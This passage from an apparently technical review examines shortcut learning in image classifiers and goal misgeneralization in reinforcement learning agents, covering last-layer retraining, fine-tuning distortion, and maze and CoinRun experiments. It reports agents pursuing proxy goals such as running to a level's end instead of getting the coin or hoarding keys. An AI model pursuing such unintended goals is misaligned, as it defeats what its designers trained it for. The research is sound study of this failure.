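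### The balance of the refitting data

Some later researchers reported that refitting the last layer helped even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data. If so, freezing the representation would offer some protection by itself. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) tested this by separately varying the balance of the data used in each stage. The minority groups ranged from 5% as large as the majority groups to the same size.

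Refitting the last layer improved worst-group accuracy substantially only when the second stage's data were better balanced than the first stage's, and it reduced accuracy when they were worse balanced. Refitting only the last layer on data with a given balance worked about as well as training the whole network on data with that balance. With the standard group proportions and no other correction, refitting either made no clear difference or reduced accuracy.

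Hill and colleagues attribute the earlier gains to hidden differences in balance. On Waterbirds, for example, the usual held-out set is better balanced than the training set. They had first suspected that the gains arose because ordinary training squeezes all training images of a class to nearly the same point in the last hidden layer while held-out images stay spread out, but they measured no such collapse within the usual length of training.

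This replication changes how to read the original result because it shows that freezing a representation does not stop a network from using a shortcut. A new last layer fitted to data containing the shortcut will use it again. A network can therefore fail by reweighting what its hidden layers already represent. But the hidden layers in this experiment were also trained on data containing the shortcut, so the experiment doesn't show that a representation not trained on such data would fail in the same way.

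### What makes a representation good

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used the same refitting procedure to investigate why networks differ in worst-group accuracy. If two networks differ before refitting but not after it, the difference was in their last layers.

Methods designed to prevent shortcuts mostly found better weights for the same information. On Waterbirds, ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 68.8% and group DRO gave 90.6%. After the last layer was refitted on balanced data, ordinary training scored 91.1% and group DRO scored 90%. Across all six datasets, which included satellite images and chest X-rays, no such method improved the refitted score by more than one or two percentage points over ordinary training.

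Weight decay showed a similar pattern on CelebA. The network trained without it had the lowest worst-group accuracy before refitting and the highest afterwards.

Architecture and pretraining mattered much more. On every dataset except the X-rays, networks with higher ordinary accuracy also had higher worst-group accuracy after refitting. Even after refitting, networks that started from random weights did poorly on Waterbirds and the satellite images, and they did somewhat worse than pretrained networks on CelebA.

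Izmailov and colleagues also refitted the last layers of networks that had never trained on the target data, to find out how much the network learns from those data. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet scored 88.2% on the worst group of Waterbirds, compared with 92.9% when its hidden layers had first trained on Waterbirds. A larger network, pretrained on a version of ImageNet that includes many of the same bird species, scored 94% without that training and 94.3% with it.

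So most of the core-feature representation that refitting recovers on Waterbirds was there before the network saw the dataset. This makes Waterbirds weaker evidence for the claim that ordinary training learns the core feature even when a shortcut is present. The claim has better support from CelebA, the satellite images and the X-rays, where training on the target data improved the refitted score of every network tested.

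They also fitted a last layer to predict the shortcut instead of the label. On Waterbirds, training had no consistent effect on how easily the background could be decoded. On CelebA, gender became harder to decode in many of the networks, even though networks trained this way rely on it. A network can therefore depend on a shortcut even if feature learning hasn't made it more prominent in the representation. On Waterbirds, ImageNet training seems to have supplied the features for both the bird and the background, as the prior supply claim would predict.

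### Full fine-tuning and the distortion argument

In all these experiments, the last layer learned from the balanced data which feature to use. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared frozen and fully trainable networks using training data from a single distribution. They either trained only a last layer on a frozen pretrained network or fine-tuned every layer on the same data, then tested both networks under ten kinds of changed conditions. They also tried a two-step method that trains the last layer first and then fine-tunes everything.

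| Test data | Full fine-tuning | Frozen features | Two-step method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution, average | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% |
| Changed conditions, average | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |
| Other kinds of the same animals (Living-17) | 77.8% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
| Photos and paintings after training on sketches (DomainNet) | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| Similar photos from another collection (STL) | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
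| A close copy of the original test set (CIFAR-10.1) | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |

Fine-tuning did better on data like the training set, but frozen features did better in eight of the ten changed conditions. The average gap of seven points comes mostly from DomainNet, artistic renditions of ImageNet objects, and photographs chosen because they fool classifiers. On DomainNet, the fine-tuned network was also five points worse on new sketches, so part of the gap there reflects a worse classifier overall.

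Kumar and colleagues explain the pattern with a two-layer linear network. A small example is f(x) = v(b · x), where b is the pretrained layer and v is the last layer. The correct output is x₁ + x₂, and pretraining has found the ideal b = (1, 1), so the network needs only v = 1. In the training data, however, x₂ is always zero.

With b frozen, training reaches v = 1 and the network is right everywhere. With b free, the gradient of b is proportional to the input, so b₁ changes but b₂ can't. The network partly fits the data by increasing b₁, which leaves v too small for inputs that depend on x₂. Gradient flow keeps b₁² − v² constant and stops when vb₁ = 1, and these two conditions give the final weights exactly.

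This gap may not come from moving features, because freezing b also removes b's term from the tangent kernel. The table therefore includes the linearized network, which trains both layers with fixed features. The table shows the output on the unseen input (0, 1), where the correct answer is 1.

| Starting value of v | b frozen | Both layers, linearized | Both layers, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
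| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| −0.5 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

When v starts at zero, feature movement causes all of the error. When v starts at 0.5, the linearized network already has more than half of the error. When v starts at −0.5, feature movement reduces the error. Frozen layers can therefore perform better in such a comparison even where feature movement helps.

The two-step method works in this example because v is already 1 when fine-tuning begins. The training error is then zero, so fine-tuning doesn't move b away from its ideal value.

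Kumar and colleagues prove that, in linear networks with many features, fine-tuning from a random last layer always leaves some error, throughout training, in directions the training data do not cover. As the pretrained features approach the ideal ones, the error of a network with frozen features becomes negligible compared with that of the fine-tuned network. The proof assumes that the test data vary in those uncovered directions.

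Several of their checks on real networks fit this account. Fine-tuning was still less accurate, at 61.3% against 67.1%, even when the stopping point was chosen by accuracy under the changed conditions. On Living-17, the two-step method moved the representation about 20 times less than ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also changed the representation of familiar kinds of animal more than that of unfamiliar kinds, but the difference was only about 13%, which is weak evidence that uneven movement explains a four-point gap in accuracy.

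The advantage of frozen features also depended on how good the pretraining was. With a weaker pretrained network, fine-tuning scored 71% on the unfamiliar animals and frozen features scored 66%. The two-step method usually did at least as well as frozen features, so the best results came from letting the features change slightly after a good initialization.

Most of these tests have no planted shortcut, and you can't tell from lower accuracy what rule the network followed instead. In the small example, the fine-tuned network responds too weakly to x₂ but doesn't adopt a rival rule, which is closer to a loss of capability than to goal misgeneralization.

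### Copying a robust network

If a good representation makes a network robust, another network might become robust by learning to copy that representation. Zhang and colleagues tested this before developing their theory of feature contamination. As teachers, they used versions of CLIP, a network pretrained on a large and varied collection of captioned images. Each student network had the same architecture as its teacher but started from random weights, and it was trained on ImageNet to reproduce the teacher's representation of each image.

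The experimenters then froze both networks, used ImageNet to fit a last layer to each, and tested them on ImageNet and five variants, including sketches and unusual photographs.

| Architecture | ImageNet: teacher | ImageNet: student | Variants: teacher | Variants: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 70.4% | 69.9% | 39.4% | 31.6% |
| ResNet-101 | 72.3% | 72.3% | 45.3% | 35.2% |
| ResNet-50x4 | 76.2% | 76.3% | 51.5% | 41.4% |
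| ResNet-50x16 | 80.2% | 79.7% | 60.6% | 48.3% |
| Vision transformer | 79.4% | 73.6% | 57.6% | 37.1% |

The four ResNet students matched their teachers on ImageNet but were 8 to 12 points worse on the variants. They still did better than networks trained on ImageNet labels alone. Zhang and colleagues measured robustness as accuracy on the variants beyond what a network's ImageNet accuracy would predict. By this measure, the students closed only about half of the gap between ordinary networks and the teachers.

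The transformer student did much worse than its teacher even on ImageNet, so its larger drop is partly a failure to copy the teacher. The same is true of the students on DomainNet and on wildlife photographs. On microscope images of tissue, the student matched its teacher on familiar data (98.3% and 98.2%) and was only three points worse on images from a different source.

Zhang and colleagues argue that shortcuts in the teacher's representation can't explain the gap, because they should affect teacher and student alike. This argument requires the student to have copied the teacher's responses on all images, but it copied them only on ImageNet photographs. Many functions give the same outputs on those photographs but different outputs on sketches, so the training data is ambiguous even when the target is the whole representation rather than just a label. The student could have learned a shortcut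 to the teacher's outputs that the teacher does not use.

They also reject the explanation that CLIP did better because it had already seen images like those in the variants, citing Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2024), who found that CLIP remained robust after they removed such images from its training data. But training data without those images can still be far more varied than ImageNet. Since teacher and student both learned their features, and no student trained lazily, the experiment mainly shows that the data used to learn a representation affect how it behaves on other data.

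### Where in the network the shortcut arises

Last-layer experiments divide a network at only one place. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, divided four image architectures into six blocks each and measured how much every block contributed. They made a clean version of each dataset, in which the shortcut did not predict the label, and a skewed version, in which it nearly always did.

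The experimenters trained two networks in parallel, starting from the same weights. The first trained only on clean images. After each step, some of its blocks were copied into the second network, whose remaining blocks trained on skewed versions of the same images and so adapted gradually to the copied ones. The experimenters also ran the reverse, copying the shared blocks from a network trained on skewed data.

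Two differences in error on clean test images then measure what the early blocks contribute:

- Shortcut encoding is the error when all blocks train on skewed data, minus the error when the early blocks train on clean data and only the later ones on skewed data.
- Core-feature forgetting is the error when the early blocks train on skewed data and the later ones on clean data, minus the error when all blocks train on clean data.

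Moving the boundary one block at a time shows how much each block contributes. Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that early layers mostly encode the shortcut and late layers mostly forget the core feature, though their detailed results are less uniform. When the shortcut was a digit stamped on CIFAR-10 photographs, a small transformer did 80% of the encoding in its second and third blocks. On CelebA, where the shortcut was gender, all four architectures did around 60% of it in the fifth block, just before the final linear layer. The difference may arise because a stamped digit is a simple local pattern, while gender is a more abstract property of a face.

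The final linear layer accounted for 67–88% of the forgetting in the networks fine-tuned on the most heavily skewed data. "Forgetting" is a slightly misleading word for this share of the extra error, because training only the last layer on clean data removes it. Consistent with the results of last-layer retraining, most of the damage was in how the last layer used the representation, and a smaller part was in the representation itself.

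The table shows the error of a ResNet-18 trained with 127 of every 128 images skewed. The two middle columns follow from the average shares that Tsoy and Konstantinov report.

| Dataset | All clean | Only last layer skewed | Only hidden layers skewed | All skewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with stamped digits | 4.3% | 4.3% | 9.3% | 25.3% |
| Waterbirds | 2.1% | 2.2% | 7.4% | 18.2% |
| CelebA | 5.9% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 19.4% |

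A last layer trained on skewed data did almost no harm if the hidden layers had trained on clean data. Most of the error appeared only when both parts had trained on skewed data. The last layer trained on the same data in the second and fourth columns, so this is some of the best evidence that feature learning on skewed data contributes to the failure.

Tsoy and Konstantinov's result seems to conflict with the finding of Hill and colleagues that a badly balanced refitting set lowers worst-group accuracy. This may be because Hill and colleagues refitted on held-out images, while Tsoy and Konstantinov trained the last layer on versions of the same images that the hidden layers were being trained on. The core feature may have separated the classes in those images so well that using the shortcut would barely have improved the last layer's fit. Tsoy and Konstantinov also measured average error,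 which can hide a large error in one group.

Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, found further evidence that training on unbalanced data makes later layers less reliable. They froze networks trained on CelebA and Waterbirds, then fitted linear classifiers to different hidden layers using the same unbalanced training data. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 56.0% from the last hidden layer and 82.0% from the best earlier layer. On Waterbirds, the figures were 79.4% and 87.1%.

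When they fitted the classifiers to held-out data from the changed distribution instead, this advantage disappeared on Waterbirds, where the last two hidden layers scored 93.9% and 94.0%. The last hidden layer therefore still contained the information about the bird, but a classifier fitted to unbalanced data was less likely to use it there. We would expect this if the later layers had made the background relatively more available.

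Uselis and Oh chose the best layer using data from the changed distribution, so their method needs some knowledge of the change. Layers at different depths also differ in more than their exposure to the shortcut, and the earlier layers had trained on the same data. Still, the comparison uses the same network and fitting data throughout, and it supports amplification more directly than Kumar and colleagues' averages do.

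### Separating the data from the movement

Frozen features have mostly done well in these experiments because earlier training on ImageNet, CLIP's larger collection or a clean version of the task had already produced a good representation of the core feature. When Kumar and colleagues used a weaker pretrained network, the advantage disappeared. A frozen layer of random weights would be an extreme case of no feature movement, but nothing in these results suggests that it would be safer, and random features models rely on shortcuts in both theory and experiment.

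An experiment that separates the effect of movement from that of data must train the same pretrained network on the same new data and vary only the amount of further movement. George and colleagues' Waterbirds runs came close to this, and the lazy run's advantage had disappeared by the end of training. Izmailov and colleagues' results help explain why. ImageNet pretraining had already supplied usable representations of both the bird and the background, so further feature learning had little to add on that dataset. A dataset where pretrained features are much poorer, such as the satellite images, would be a stronger test.

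## Goal misgeneralization in trained reinforcement learning agents

Direct evidence about goal misgeneralization has to come from agents. In the main experiments, a convolutional network learned to act from pixels, and training could change every layer. None of these studies includes a lazily trained copy of the network, so they can show which goals such agents acquire and some of what their networks represent, but not whether an agent with fixed features would have done better.

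### Coins, cheese, lines and keys

Langosco and colleagues tested three environments besides CoinRun. All come from Procgen, a suite of simple video games with randomly generated levels. The agents trained on 100,000 levels, which were varied enough for them to learn to navigate unfamiliar ones. But in each game, a proxy was correlated with the reward throughout training.

In the first maze, the agent was a mouse that earned its reward by reaching a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the experimenters placed it at random, the mouse still went to the corner. In the second maze, the target was a yellow diagonal line in a random position, so the agent could not find it by going to a fixed location. The test levels contained a yellow gem and a red line instead. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which it had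 to cross the red line to get there.

In Keys and Chests, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

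An agent with the intended goal would also need to recognize keys and chests, so this failure seems to depend on how much weight the agent gives to those features. In CoinRun, by contrast, an agent can run right without recognizing a coin, so it may never have learned the core feature well.

### Exceptions in training

Moving the coin to a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization in CoinRun, and moving it in more levels reduced misgeneralization further. Langosco and colleagues compared these agents with a baseline that measured how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Even the agent trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed it less often than this baseline, so the coin had some influence on its behaviour.

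Going from no exceptions to 2% is a bigger change than it looks, because exceptions pushed the idealized XOR network toward the core feature. Two per cent was evidently enough here, but the theorem behind minimax regret training implies that rarer exceptions may not be enough.

The proxy was harder to remove in the cheese maze. The experimenters trained agents with the cheese anywhere in a square region at the upper right, and varied the side of the region from 1 to 16 cells. The agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which somewhat surprised the researchers. One likely reason is that the rule "go to the upper right, then take the cheese once it is close" works in all of these levels, whereas "run right" can fail when the coin is placed anywhere in a level. Whether the target's movement makes the proxy fail may matter more than how often the target moves.

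### The policy and the value function

The agents learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that trains a policy (the actor) and a value function (the critic) together. The actor chooses actions. The critic estimates future reward from the current state, and its estimates guide the actor's training. Langosco and colleagues examined the actor and the critic separately in CoinRun.

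Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The experimenters then made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it ran through and kept going right, although a policy that followed the critic would have stayed at the wall, where the estimate was highest. The policy's proxy (moving right) was therefore different from the critic's (being at the wall).

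Both outputs receive the same learned representation from a shared convolutional network. They generalized differently, so this representation did not by itself determine the goal. The layers above it and the different quantities that the outputs learn to produce must also have mattered.

This evidence calls for caution because the agent never saw anything beyond the wall in training, so the critic's lower estimates there may reflect unfamiliarity more than a preference for the wall. A critic's estimates can also be unaffected by a coin that the shared layers represent well.

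### What counts as pursuing a goal

To tell a goal from a habit, Langosco and colleagues compare a mixture of goal-directed policies with a mixture of arbitrary ones, which they call devices. The probability of a path τ under each mixture is

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

Here R is a reward function, d is a device, and the weights η represent the prior plausibility of each. A policy with low test reward counts as misgeneralizing its goal if p_agent is larger on average than the corresponding probability for devices. The probability of each candidate goal R is proportional to p(τ | R) η(R).

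The experimenters tested the definition on a 20 × 20 grid. The possible goals were to reach a particular square or to reach the true target wherever it was. The agent could see only the type of square ahead of it. The experimenters generated paths using a rule, so the right answer was known. In the table, a lower number means a better explanation.

| Kind of path | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability of "agent" |
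|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the target in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old position after the target moves | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random until it meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
| Reaches the target wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The definition separates the second path from the third, as intended. But none of these paths came from a trained network, and the researchers acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments. Choosing a sensible η is also hard. *CoinRun* (2023) uses a simpler criterion, which requires that an agent maximize some other reward in both training and test environments, and that this coincide with maximizing the intended reward only in training.

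Another approach is to intervene on the environment and check whether the agent adapts. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) applies this to CoinRun. The standard agent continues to the end of the level even when it is guaranteed to get the coin, so it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places stops heading for the end if a coin is right in front of it, so getting the coin was something this agent intended.

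All these criteria concern only behaviour, so a competent network whose features never changed during training could meet them as well as any other.

### Correct rewards and simple goals

In Shah and colleagues' examples of goal misgeneralization, the reward was correct, as it was in CoinRun. One example is Monster Gridworld, which the forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* discusses. The agent scores by collecting apples while five monsters chase it, and each shield it picks up destroys one monster. Training episodes are short and full of monsters, so shields matter about as much as apples. In longer test episodes, the agent keeps collecting shields after all the monsters are gone, even though the reward was for apples throughout.

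In a second gridworld, the agent earns its reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. The best policy keeps seven or eight alive. At first, the agent chops every tree it finds and depletes its surroundings. But training never stops, and the agent eventually learns to chop only when more than six trees remain. This pattern seems to have been reproducible over 256 runs. The depleted environment became training data, as the changed coin positions did when Langosco and colleagues moved some of the coins.

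The post's two contributors suspect that training favours simple goals by default. They argue that a simple goal fixes fewer of the network's parameters, so more settings of the weights produce it and gradient descent is more likely to find one. A respondent suggests that the order in which a network learns things matters more. Neither side ran any experiments. The parameter-counting argument doesn't depend on whether features change during training, and a model with a fixed kernel also learns some patterns faster than others, so neither idea points to feature learning in particular.

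### Colour, shape and the random seed

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, reexamined the maze with the yellow line and found a flaw in the original test. The game shrinks each picture from 512 × 512 to 64 × 64 pixels before the agent receives it. In the larger mazes, this made the line vanish about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time, so an agent that went to the gem may not have seen the line.

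They therefore built a simpler version, with a 5 × 5 maze, no dead ends and objects in pure colours. This also cut training time from 40 hours to 40 minutes per run, so they could train more than 1,000 agents. In the main experiment, they trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, and tested each on the same 1,000 levels. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, while a random agent took 96, so a loss of competence would have been easy to spot.

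Most of the agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original study, and several had no preference. When the experimenters replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem, mostly without losing competence. The agents differed only in their random seed, so the seed alone could change which goal an agent learned.

Their explanation is based on how a computer stores colour. A yellow object is bright in the red and green channels and dark in the blue, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel, and nothing in training favours one of them. If it uses the green channel, it can't see a red line on a black background. In a test on black backgrounds, the agents' choice between a green and a red line predicted their choice between the gem and a red line with an R² of 0.56,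 which leaves a little under half of the variation unexplained.

Colour channels can't fully explain the agents' choices. A green line and a yellow gem are equally bright in the green channel, so an agent that uses this channel and goes to the line must also be responding to shape or some other cue. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, which is visible in only one channel, and expected no goal misgeneralization. When given a choice between a yellow line and a red gem, the agents split roughly evenly, which is even harder to explain.

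These results qualify Langosco and colleagues' finding that agents behaved consistently across seeds. The same 100 agents looked fairly uniform in the test with a red line but divided in the test with a green one, so consistency depends partly on the choice of test. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the background textures, which are not evenly balanced across the colour channels, made the red-line result more uniform. If so, the bias came from how available each channel was in the input, which would also affect a fixed kernel.

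Variation between seeds is also weak evidence about feature learning. Lazy agents might well have varied in the same way, because the seed also sets the training levels and, in networks of ordinary width, the starting kernel.

### Preferences between unfamiliar objects

Brown and Young tried to map everything an agent prefers, not just whether it picks the intended object. They used 12 target objects, one for each combination of three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). They trained one agent on each object, then trained eight copies of each agent, each on a different second target. This gave 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two, or 108 in all. Each stage lasted 3 million steps, in random 8 × 8 mazes.

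For the tests, they added green and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Every agent played 100 episodes with each pair. They then gave each object a score s for each agent, so that the probability of its choosing A over B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))).

Excluding near ties, scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. This figure covers 298 agents, including some that trained with a distractor, a second object that had no effect on the reward. A network with a fixed kernel will also rank the objects in a single order if it responds to each one according to its similarity to the training target, so such coherent preferences are not evidence of feature learning.

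Shape tended to influence the agents' preferences more than colour did. The cross had the strongest effect and black, the colour of the walls, had the weakest. An agent trained on a red cross, for example, preferred crosses to red objects. There were exceptions, such as an agent trained on a red diamond, which preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

This is the reverse of the preference for colour in the yellow-line maze. The studies used different network architectures, colours and object sizes. Each object here filled a cell of 16 × 16 pixels, whereas an object in the original yellow-line maze could shrink to between one and four pixels. Neither result supports a general rule that agents prefer one kind of feature.

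An agent trained in two stages, first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross, still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. Without distractors, the second stage contained no blue diamonds, so nothing in it penalized the old preference. If the two targets shared a feature, the preference for that feature grew stronger and the preference for the new feature grew less than usual. For example, an agent that moved from a red diamond to a red cross had a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained on the red cross alone. The order of the stages therefore mattered when the targets shared a feature, but Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order otherwise.

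### A small model of how preferences change

To predict these patterns from the training history, Brown and Young use a model they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with a list w of ten numbers. Let φ(x) mark which colour and shape an object x has. The value of the object is

v(x) = φ(x) · S w,

where S is a 10 × 10 matrix that stays the same for all agents. With a target g alone in the maze, the model agent reaches it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−v(g))). Simulated training adjusts w to raise this probability, plus τ times its entropy, a term that keeps the agent from becoming perfectly reliable. Training comes to rest when v(g) = 1/τ. By then, the value of any other object x has changed by

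[K(x, g) / K(g, g)] × (1/τ − v(g)),  with  K(x, g) = φ(x)ᵀ S Sᵀ φ(g),

where v(g) is the target's value when the stage began.

Brown and Young interpret S Sᵀ as a measure of similarity between objects. It is also the tangent kernel of their model. Because v is linear in w, this kernel never changes, so their account of how agents acquire goals describes lazy learning.

Their fitted numbers can be used to work out what a fixed kernel can do. The fitted τ is 0.698, so each stage ends when the target's value reaches 1.43. The kernel of each feature with itself is 8.88 for the cross, 4.52 for red and 3.50 for the diamond. The values below are calculated from these and the fitted off-diagonal entries, assuming for simplicity that all values start at zero.

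| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

After training on the red diamond, the second stage gives the cross a value of only 0.36 instead of 0.97. Red already contributes much of the new target value, so less is left to learn, much as in gradient starvation. The diamond keeps almost all of its old value. Reversing the stages more than doubles the final value of the cross. Starting from the fitted values instead of zero changes the numbers but not the pattern (the cross gets 0.28 after the red diamond and 1.63 alone).

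So early goals can persist and inhibit later ones in a model whose features don't change. This doesn't prove that the real agents worked that way. Brown and Young fitted S to the behaviour of networks that had learned features, and feature learning within a single stage may be partly why the cross's entry is so large.

The average KL divergence between predicted and observed choices measures how well the model fits. It is zero for a perfect prediction.

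| Model | Loss on all agents |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.368 |
| Last training stage only | 0.204 |
| No effects of one feature on another | 0.177 |
| Both stages, order ignored | 0.153 |
| Full model | 0.151 |
| Best possible if feature values add up | 0.125 |
| Best possible with one score per object | 0.092 |

The full model has 57 parameters for all 298 agents and achieves 89% of the largest improvement over guessing that a model with additive feature values could achieve. Most of its advantage comes from information about both training targets. Information about their order added almost nothing, so the order effects, though real, explain little of the variation.

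The more informative test used a model fitted only to one-stage agents. Its loss on two-stage agents was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for guessing. If the first stage had radically changed which objects the network treats as alike, similarities estimated from single-stage training would probably have predicted the effect of the second stage poorly. This is modest evidence that the first stage left those similarities largely intact, but it doesn't show how far the features moved from their random starting point.

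Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that seeds can change an agent's preferences, so the individual examples are less reliable than the averages over many agents. Brown and Young also tested only one architecture, one algorithm and one kind of maze.

### Does the agent still represent the intended goal?

An agent that ignores the coin may have no representation of it, or may have one that its policy underuses. In classifiers trained on CelebA, refitting the last layer showed that the second explanation was largely right for hair colour. Researchers have begun to look for representations of the intended goal inside agents' networks.

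Reward doesn't always teach an agent the features its task depends on. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) trained recurrent networks to steer a hidden machine with a few internal states. Each symbol moves the machine to a new state. The agent chooses about half of the symbols and earns a reward only if the machine ends in an accepting state. In one task, the number of 1s had to be even. Allchin then tested whether a linear classifier, or probe, fitted to the network's activity could identify the machine's true state.

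The probe failed on 86 of 103 machines in which no symbol ever merges two states into one. The same kind of network could represent the state when Allchin trained it with labels, so lack of capacity wasn't the cause. In most of these failures the agent also earned low reward, so they were failures of capability. Agents rarely earned high reward without representing the state. CoinRun is less demanding, because an agent can earn full reward in training without representing the intended goal, since the wall is as good a guide as the coin.

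A failed probe is also ambiguous. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The classifiers failed, which the paper attributes to the many different sets of weights that can implement the same goal. This is evidence against reading goals from weights, but it leaves open whether they can be read from a network's activations.

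The most direct evidence comes from activity in one of Langosco and colleagues' cheese-maze agents. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) chose an agent trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5 × 5 squares. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and to the top right corner diverged, and it reached the cheese in 71% of them. Three distances, including the distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted the outcome with 82% accuracy. The agent was more likely to go for nearby cheese.

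Mini and colleagues interpret this behavior as two goals, each active in different circumstances. The behavior would also be consistent with a single rule of heading for the corner and taking any cheese the agent comes near. That rule works perfectly in training.

About halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 of 128 hidden channels (grids of activity that preserve the layout of the maze) that were active at the position of the cheese. To test whether the policy used these channels, they replaced the activity in them with activity from other mazes. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often drew the agent toward the matching part of the maze, though it was harder to steer to places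 far from its usual path to the corner.

This agent therefore represented the intended target, and its policy responded to that representation, though not reliably enough to reach the cheese every time. As with hair colour, the failure lay at least partly in how later layers used the information. Moving the cheese itself steered the agent better than any edit to the 11 channels, so the network probably also tracked the cheese in other ways.

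The result may not carry over to CoinRun. During training, the cheese moved around within its corner, so the agent had to locate it to collect its reward, whereas the coin was always beside the wall. The result also doesn't show that feature learning built the representation. Cheese has a distinctive colour, and a convolutional layer preserves positions even with random weights, so some channels might have tracked the cheese before training. Repeating the search in an untrained copy of the network would show how many did.

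## Could an agent with fixed features misgeneralize its goal?

Yes, and an agent with only two inputs is enough to show it. The agent stands in a corridor and goes left or right. Its first input gives the direction to the exit, as +3 for right and −3 for left. Its second gives the direction to a coin, as +1 or −1. If x is the pair of inputs and w the pair of weights that training adjusts, the agent goes right with probability

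1 / (1 + e^(−w · x)).

The agent gets a reward of 1 for going toward the coin and 0 otherwise. In training, the coin is always on the same side as the exit, so the input is always (3, 1) or (−3, −1).

Let P be the probability that the agent makes the correct choice. This is also its expected reward, and its gradient with respect to the weights is

P(1 − P) × (3, 1).

Every update is therefore proportional to (3, 1). If the weights start at zero, they always equal k × (3, 1) for some number k that grows during training. The exit then contributes 3 × 3k = 9k to the decision and the coin contributes 1 × k = k, so the exit counts nine times as much.

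At k = 0.5 the two contributions are 4.5 and 0.5, and the agent chooses correctly 99.3% of the time. If the coin is on the opposite side from the exit, the contributions are 4.5 and −0.5, which add up to 4, and the agent heads for the exit with probability 98.2%.

The features stay fixed throughout training. The gradient of w · x with respect to the weights is x, so the tangent kernel is always x · x′. Whether the agent goes to the coin or the exit depends only on the sizes of their inputs. If both inputs had size 1, the agent would choose the exit half the time, and if the coin's input were larger, it would go to the coin 98.2% of the time. Training never changes the weights along (1, −3), the direction perpendicular to (3, 1), so the agent never learns to tell the coin from the exit.

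### Is it a goal?

This agent has no plan or memory, so one could object that it has a reflex rather than a goal. The usual reply is that definitions of goal misgeneralization refer only to behaviour.

A longer corridor makes the reply more convincing. If the agent chooses again at every step, it will reach the exit from any starting point, and it will turn round if someone moves the exit behind it. Moving the coin to the other side hardly affects the agent, which then takes ten steps without a mistake 83% of the time and usually corrects the mistakes it makes.

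This reply is not conclusive. Langosco and colleagues compare goal-directed policies with arbitrary ones, and "step toward the exit" is also a very simple arbitrary policy. Whether the agent counts as goal-directed therefore depends on how plausible one considers such reflexes beforehand. But the same doubt applies to the CoinRun agent, whose policy may be little more than "run right".

The two-input agent is also a special case of a model that Brown and Young fitted to much larger maze agents, whose behaviour it predicts. In that model, each update is proportional to a fixed vector that depends on the training target. With two features of size 3 and 1, and no entropy term, that update is exactly the one above. Brown and Young point out that their model closely resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal conditioning, which predicts overshadowing. When two cues always appear together, the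 animal learns mostly about the more noticeable one, just as the two-input agent learns mostly about the exit rather than the coin.

A decision tree is a less artificial example of a policy without hidden layers. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) trained one on a small gridworld where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava was always in the same place. Each split in the tree checks whether a certain object is in a certain square of the agent's 3 × 3 view.

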